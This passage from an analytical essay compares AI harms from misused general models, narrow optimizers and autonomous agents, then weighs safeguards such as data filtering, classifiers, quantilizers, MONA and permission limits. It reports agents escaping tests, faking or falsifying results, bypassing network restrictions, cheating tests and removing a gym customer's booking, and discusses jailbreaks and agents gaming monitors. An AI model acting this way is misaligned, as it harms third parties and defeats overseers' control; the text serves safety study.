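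The available counts rarely come with a denominator. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that there were 832 such accounts in the year to March 2026, and that 67.3% of them had used AI to make tools for attacks. These figures don't show what share of users are attackers or how many attackers went undetected. METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, left a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. California's figure of 80 covers one company and uses a different definition.

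The UK institute's result is an exception. The institute recorded 19 actions in 122 runs, so at most 16% of the runs contained one. The usual filters were off, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers. The German petrol study is stronger in another way, because it compares stations that adopted the software with stations that didn't. No threat report includes a similar comparison.

The kinds of system differ most in how easily their harms are detected. A break-in leaves traces in a computer's records, and someone can name the victim and the date, but there is no such record of an evening lost to a feed or an extra two cents on a litre of petrol. Narrow optimizers could therefore do more total harm than general agents and still produce far fewer recorded incidents.

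#### Who writes the records

Most of the information comes from organizations with something to gain or lose. A threat report makes a company look vigilant and its models look powerful. Anthropic selects the most notable and novel cases for its reports and says they are not typical. It also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models and credits their safeguards, but outsiders can't check how hard it looked. On the other side, California and the plaintiffs in the platform cases have a stake in winning.

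Companies may also keep incidents to themselves. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, and the public learned of it from Reuters (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI did publish its findings on the Hugging Face attack, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists things the company still hadn't disclosed.

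Even METR's independent investigation depended on OpenAI, which set the dates it covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack and the model's analysis contained errors.

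The agent cases are limited evidence about products because safeguards were missing. The harm was still real, since Hugging Face and the Indian organizations never agreed to be part of a test. Developers have to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so at least some of the danger from general agents arises before anyone can buy them.

### The cases compared

The GPT-4o update gets its own column because it involved a broad system but had the hazard profile of a feed.

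| | General models used by attackers | The GPT-4o update | Narrow optimizers | General agents in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who supplied the harmful goal** | Criminals and state groups | OpenAI, unintentionally, by rewarding approval | Operators seeking sales, profit or attention | Developers set a test, and the agents chose harmful means |
| **How harm came about** | The model did skilled work, and increasingly most of the attack | Flattery and encouragement of bad decisions | Selling too fast; higher prices; compulsive use | Break-ins to cheat on a test or go beyond an assigned task |
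| **How far it spread** | From one victim to hundreds of organizations | Potentially to hundreds of millions of users | Across a market or a platform's whole audience | To other companies and governments in several countries |
| **Who noticed** | The model's developer, the victim or a security firm | Users, within days | Everyone, in the flash crash; economists, parents and courts, after years, in the other cases | Usually the developer, often months later; Hugging Face noticed for itself |
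| **Who could stop it** | The developer, unless attackers had stolen access or their own copy | OpenAI, by restoring the old version | An exchange, in seconds; otherwise an operator with little reason to, or a court or regulator | The developer and the victim, once they knew |

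## Which safeguards suit which system

Some safeguards control who can use a system's knowledge, which suits broad systems that people might misuse. Anthropic, for example, could stop an extortionist by closing an account. Closing accounts would not lower petrol prices in Germany, because station owners there used their pricing software as its makers intended. Safeguards that change what a system optimizes, and how hard, suit pricing programs and feeds. General agents may need something more drastic, such as taking away part of their knowledge, foresight or freedom to act.

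### Keeping dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it

#### Filtering the training data

A model that never learned dangerous information can't pass it on. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several small language models from scratch, some of them without texts related to dangerous biology. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the flagged documents. In another, a second model read some of them and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

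Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, and anyone with a copy of the model can typically undo them with a few hundred steps of further training. Models pretrained on filtered data have resisted such training for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, or roughly 2,000 books.

Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried held up when someone both trained the models further and gave them such information. Their models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and a more capable model might work out some of what its developers had removed.

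Results for specialized biology models are less encouraging. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well on protein models but that its effects might not last through further training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes similar evidence for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Its developers had left certain viruses out of the training data, and other researchers partly restored the missing abilities by training it on some of those viruses. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

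#### Refusals and classifiers

In refusal training, developers reward a model for declining dangerous requests. This takes few resources, but the refusals may not carry over to new settings. In Pan and colleagues' tests, a model that often refused harmful requests as a chatbot rarely refused them as an agent.

Companies therefore add classifiers, separate models that read the conversation and block dangerous exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system from Anthropic. A detector that uses very little compute screens every conversation by reading the main model's internal signals. It passes suspicious conversations to a more careful classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it. Because the detector doesn't block anything itself, it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

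The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

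Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore get worse help than the model's normal test scores suggest.

Anthropic tested its own product, but outside testers have seen similar progress. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. It went from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

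Safeguards cover only the kinds of misuse a company chooses to guard against. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes one model that his AISI team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The team also found that more capable models were hardly any more resistant, so we can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. In 2026 the same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Safeguards that take experts a few hours to break would stop most curious teenagers, but probably not a state intelligence service.

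#### Vetted customers and screened orders

With tiered access, a company gives the public a restricted model and gives vetted organizations fuller access. OpenAI does this with its biology model GPT-Rosalind. Tiered access lets a vaccine laboratory ask questions that a classifier would otherwise block, but it depends on customers keeping their access secure, and criminals already steal access keys.

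Other people may also be able to build a similar tool, which would make managed access less effective. AISI has therefore tested whether coding agents can recreate published biological AI tools from limited information. Many of these tools have no safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* that 95% of leading language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of other notable biological models.

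Defences outside the model work no matter which model an attacker used. Someone who has used a computer to plan a biological attack still needs physical materials, and many companies that make DNA check the order and the customer. AI can redesign proteins to escape older screening software, but the update that Wittmann and colleagues tested catches nearly all the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Screening protects only against attackers who order from a company that screens, and it has no equivalent for propaganda, which needs no materials.

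#### What open-weight models change

Refusal training, classifiers and vetting work best when the developer itself runs the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, users can remove these protections. Davies said in a talk that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, a gap Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In hacking, the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for two recent open models, down from six to ten months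 through most of 2025.

If a company restricts a model to vetted customers in January, anyone may be able to download one about as capable in May. That delay is useful if defenders can act within four months. Security firms with early access can find and repair software flaws before attackers have the same help, but developing a vaccine or preparing hospitals for a new disease usually takes much longer. The four-month average also covers general ability, so it doesn't show when a particular dangerous skill will become available, especially if open-model developers filter their data.

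Governments could limit which models companies may publish. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes deciding how openly to release each model according to its demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on the release of powerful models, like those on details of nuclear technology. Either policy would have to apply before release, and some researchers would lose access to models they now study freely.

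### Restraining a narrow optimizer

#### Choosing a better measure

Vetting users would not stop a feed from wasting their time, because the users mean no harm. The operator could instead change the measure that the feed optimizes, for example by including survey answers, using one of the alternative rankings described earlier, or adding a penalty for changing users' tastes.

A new measure can look good in a trial and fail later. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, describes four versions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The four versions tend to appear in the following order as optimization gets stronger. The examples use a hypothetical feed that ranks videos by viewers' satisfaction ratings.

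- Regressional: the videos with the best ratings partly got them by luck, so they are not quite as good as they look.
- Causal: people in a good mood give higher ratings, so the feed can improve its figures by asking for ratings on Friday evenings.
- Extremal: ratings reflect quality among ordinary videos, but the highest ratings of all go to videos that flatter the viewer's prejudices.
- Adversarial: video makers learn to get high ratings without making better videos.

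A trial lasting a few weeks might reveal only the milder problems.

#### Optimizing less hard

An operator could also keep the measure and pursue it less strongly. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in 2015, called a quantilizer. It starts with a distribution $P$ of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as what human employees would do. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. As defined in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the chance of action $x$ (ignoring ties) becomes

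$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the best fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was among people, so a rare disaster stays fairly rare even if nobody can recognize it in advance.

Suppose a news site's editors are equally likely to write any of 1,000 headlines for a story. Of these, 999 are honest and would attract between 0 and 100 clicks, spread evenly. The other is a lie that would attract 150.

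| How the program picks | Chance of the lie | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Any headline at random | 0.1% | 50 |
| At random from the best 10% | 1% | 96 |
| At random from the best 1% | 10% | 105 |
| The single best headline | 100% | 150 |

Picking a headline from the best 10% nearly doubles the clicks and keeps the chance of picking the lie at 1%. Narrowing the choice further mostly adds risk, because the honest headlines can bring in only a few more clicks.

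The protection weakens with repetition. If the site publishes 100 such stories, the chance of at least one lie at the 10% setting is about 63%. The site could accept that risk if a lie led only to an embarrassing correction, but not if it started a riot. The method also depends on the starting distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. If the editors already exaggerate, so will the quantilizer. A feed's logs would be a poor starting point because years of engagement ranking have shaped them.

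A company could also undo its quantilizer's restraint without noticing, by trying many versions and keeping whichever earns the most clicks. This selection would optimize for clicks even though the program does not.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects limiting the amount of optimization for advanced agents. It argues that such limits would weaken good plans as much as bad ones, and so reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. The objection is strong for an agent that has to find an unusual solution to a hard problem, but weaker for a video feed, where the difference between a very good video and the best one may matter little to the viewer.

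#### Limiting actions and bringing in auditors

An operator or regulator can limit a narrow optimizer's actions without understanding how it chooses them. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, US regulators introduced pauses in trading for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast. Such halts work best when damage is quick and visible, but they can backfire if people rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China suspended its new market-wide halts within a week, partly because of that concern.

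Outside audits suit harms like high petrol prices better than a pause, which would do little because the prices build up over a year without any alarming moment. An auditor could run a pricing program against copies of itself in a simulated market, as Calvano and colleagues did, and check whether prices settle above the competitive level. For a feed, the auditor would need a long experiment on engagement weights, like the one described earlier.

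The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor that depends on the platform for its fee and data has some reason to be lenient, which was also a difficulty with METR's investigation at OpenAI. An audit only produces information, and the operator often profits from the harm, so someone with authority over the operator must act on the findings.

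### Removing a property from a general agent

Controlling the users of a general agent is not enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no malicious user. A better measure of the goal may not be enough either, because an agent with broad knowledge can find many unintended ways to satisfy it. Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires knowledge, goals and the ability to act. If they are right, developers could weaken one of these instead.

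#### Less knowledge

Bengio and colleagues suggest training an agent on limited data for one task, or having it learn that task from a general model without acquiring the rest of the model's knowledge. This approach suits a self-driving car, which can do its job without knowing anything about persuasion. It is harder to limit an office assistant's knowledge, because customers want it to understand whatever they bring up. An agent with a search tool may also be able to look up what its developers left out, as O'Brien and colleagues' experiment suggests.

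#### A shorter horizon

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for every reward that follows. An agent can therefore learn to prepare a trick now that pays off many steps later. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give each action credit only for its immediate reward $r_t$ and an overseer's judgement $r_t^A$ of how much the action helps with what comes next:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k \geq t} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + r_t^A$$

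One test case for MONA is an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if its program passes. With thorough tests it passes half the time, so it expects 5 points, but with trivial tests it always passes and earns 10. Ordinary training therefore teaches it to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests excludes the later 10 points. If an overseer rates thorough tests at 8 and trivial ones at 2, the agent learns to write thorough ones.

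The agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by writing tests that only look thorough. Farquhar and colleagues accept this because they think single-step cheating is easier to address. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also prefers a short horizon to weaker optimization, since a short horizon need not hurt performance on short tasks. But the agent can learn long-term strategies only if the overseer sees their value, so it may miss a good plan that nobody understands. Developers must also avoid other kinds of selection. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, copying successful programs undid short-sightedness.

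#### Fewer ways to act

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe five levels of control that a model can have over the software around it. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the software does next. Higher levels let the model choose between fixed paths, use tools that people have selected, and decide when to continue. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people grow with each level and that developers should stop short of the last, where an agent might override human control.

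An agent's permissions are much harder to enforce than to write down. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, discuss an Australian who asked his AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it removed the person at the front. The user asked it to reverse this at once, but it couldn't. Nobody had meant to give the agent this power, and ordinary customers could not see the option in their app.

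Lu and Bengio find similar gaps in the 2026 test incidents. OpenAI's agents had restricted internet access for downloading software packages, but they used the package service to get past the restriction. Anthropic's test agents were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Restricting an agent's actions therefore depends on the security of every system it can reach, and a capable agent is good at finding the weak ones.

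#### A predictor with a veto

Bengio and colleagues would also apply the Scientist AI guardrail to an agent's actions. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. If the risk exceeds a limit people have set, the system blocks the patch, refers it to a person or uses a safer alternative.

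Using a predictor to check an agent's plans keeps the agent's breadth and most of its freedom, but Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent. Even a good predictor could have trouble with an agent that searches hard for approval, because the agent is then optimizing against the predictor's risk estimate. If the predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000, and the agent tries 1,000 different harmful plans, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will get through, assuming independent errors. Limiting how many plans the agent may propose would help, as would stopping it after repeated rejections.

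### Proposals not to build such agents

Some researchers think that nobody should build the most dangerous agents until there is a reliable way to control them. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Michael Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that if an agent plans over long periods more effectively than people can, developers can't safely establish whether it is safe. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, but if the test doesn't, a capable agent may recognize this and behave well until it has a real chance.

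"Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents" proposes that governments prohibit long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability, which regulators would estimate from the resources used to build them, such as computing power. Developers would have to report those resources before an agent reached the prohibited level. The proposal is narrower than a ban on powerful AI because it would not cover predictors or short-term agents. The ban may be hard to enforce, because someone can put a permitted model in a scaffold that keeps it pursuing a goal for months.

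Aguirre sets the limit at systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future* he argues that tools without all three could provide almost everything people want from AI. For example, a biologist with good tools doesn't need an artificial biologist to replace her. For tools that act autonomously, he wants guarantees that state a probability of failure and give a reason to believe it, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He suggests that mathematical proof could eventually supply some of these guarantees, for instance by showing that a person can always switch a system off.

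Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases will take longer to arrive without general agents, and that this is a real drawback. He replies that people can build general agents later if they turn out to be safe, but may be unable to undo a disaster. This is a good argument for a short delay, but it gets weaker as the delay grows. About 60 million people die each year, and a later cure won't help those whom an earlier one would have saved. The economic cost could also be large, if Sytsma's comparison of Tool World and Agent World is even roughly right.

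Competition is probably the harder objection. A company that gives up general agents may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a pause by the leading company alone would gain little time. Countries face the same problem, and military planners may fear falling behind a rival more than they fear an accident. Aguirre answers that winning such a race would not help, because a superintelligent system would take power from whichever country built it. He wants the US government to fund a large programme to develop secure and controllable AI instead.

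His answer works only if governments believe they would lose control. A government that expects to keep control, or doubts that superintelligence is close, still has reason to race. Each country would also want to verify that the others were complying. Large computing centres are fairly easy to find, which is one reason to regulate resources. Such regulation becomes less useful if developers learn to build the same agents with less computing power.

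### One hospital, three systems

Suppose a hospital is short of beds and considers three AI systems. The first is a general adviser that answers questions from doctors and managers. The second is a scheduler that sets discharge dates and gets a higher score for shorter stays. The third is a general agent told to keep 20 beds free. It can read records, message staff, book ambulances and edit the bed list.

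| Safeguard | General adviser | Bed scheduler | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on dangerous questions | Blocks many of them | Has no questions to read | Sees mostly routine messages |
| Counting readmissions in the score | Has no such score | Discourages very early discharge | Adds another figure to manipulate |
| Quantilizing each decision | Has no decisions to rank | Keeps unusual discharges rare | Gives little protection over a long plan |
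| Training on immediate results plus approval | Could reward flattery | Works if a doctor judges later effects | Removes the reward for delayed tricks |
| Restricting permissions | Does nothing about harmful advice | Keeps it to beds and dates | Works only if other software enforces it |

The adviser's main danger is misuse, for instance by an employee who wants to poison a patient unnoticed. Filtering poisons out of its training data would be a mistake, because doctors need that information to treat overdoses. The filtering might also fail, since the adviser could find the same facts in the hospital's medical library. A classifier, staff logins and a record of every question are more suitable. The classifier would be useless on the scheduler, which receives no questions and whose output might be "bed 14, Tuesday", which looks harmless even if the patient in bed 14 needs another week.

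The scheduler needs a better measure. Suppose that each readmission uses eight more days in a bed.

| Days before discharge | Chance of readmission | Expected days in a bed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5.8 |
| 4 | 14% | 5.1 |
| 3 | 40% | 6.2 |

If only the first stay counts, the scheduler will choose three days. If readmissions count too, it will choose four, which is better for the hospital and probably for most patients. But a patient who dies at home is never readmitted, which improves the score. The hospital would also have to count deaths after discharge and have someone outside the bed office check the figures.

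The same change could fail with the general agent, because it could reduce readmissions by sending returning patients to another hospital or by recording them as new cases, much as an agent in Li and colleagues' tests falsified laboratory results. A scheduler that can only output a bed and a date can't do either.

A quantilizer could keep the scheduler close to what doctors do. If doctors make a dangerously early discharge once in 1,000 decisions, a scheduler that picks from the best tenth of their decisions would do so at most 1% of the time. The general agent has to carry out plans with many steps. If it quantilizes each step separately with the same setting, a harmful sequence of ten steps could become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was among people, so the limit would offer no protection. Quantilizing over complete plans would keep the limit at ten times, but the hospital would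 need a trustworthy collection of complete plans to start from.

Short-horizon training, by contrast, could help with the agent, which would no longer gain from altering a record today to meet a target next month. But a scheduler credited only for beds that were free tomorrow would ignore the patients who return next week. To make up for what the short horizon leaves out, a doctor would have to judge each discharge, much as the overseer approves actions in MONA.

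The agent needs tight permissions and a check on each important action, preferably by a predictor that isn't rewarded when beds become free. The agent should be able to suggest moving a patient but should need a nurse's consent to do it. The hospital would also have to test whether its booking software enforces that rule, since a patient could otherwise lose a bed the way the Australian gym customer lost a place in a class.

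Hospitals may not choose among these systems so deliberately. A supplier could sell the adviser one year and connect it to the bed list the next, as a convenience for staff. The classifier and the staff logins would still work as before, and perhaps nobody would ask what the adviser could now do between questions. The hospital should treat the connection like buying a new system and test the adviser again before switching the connection on.
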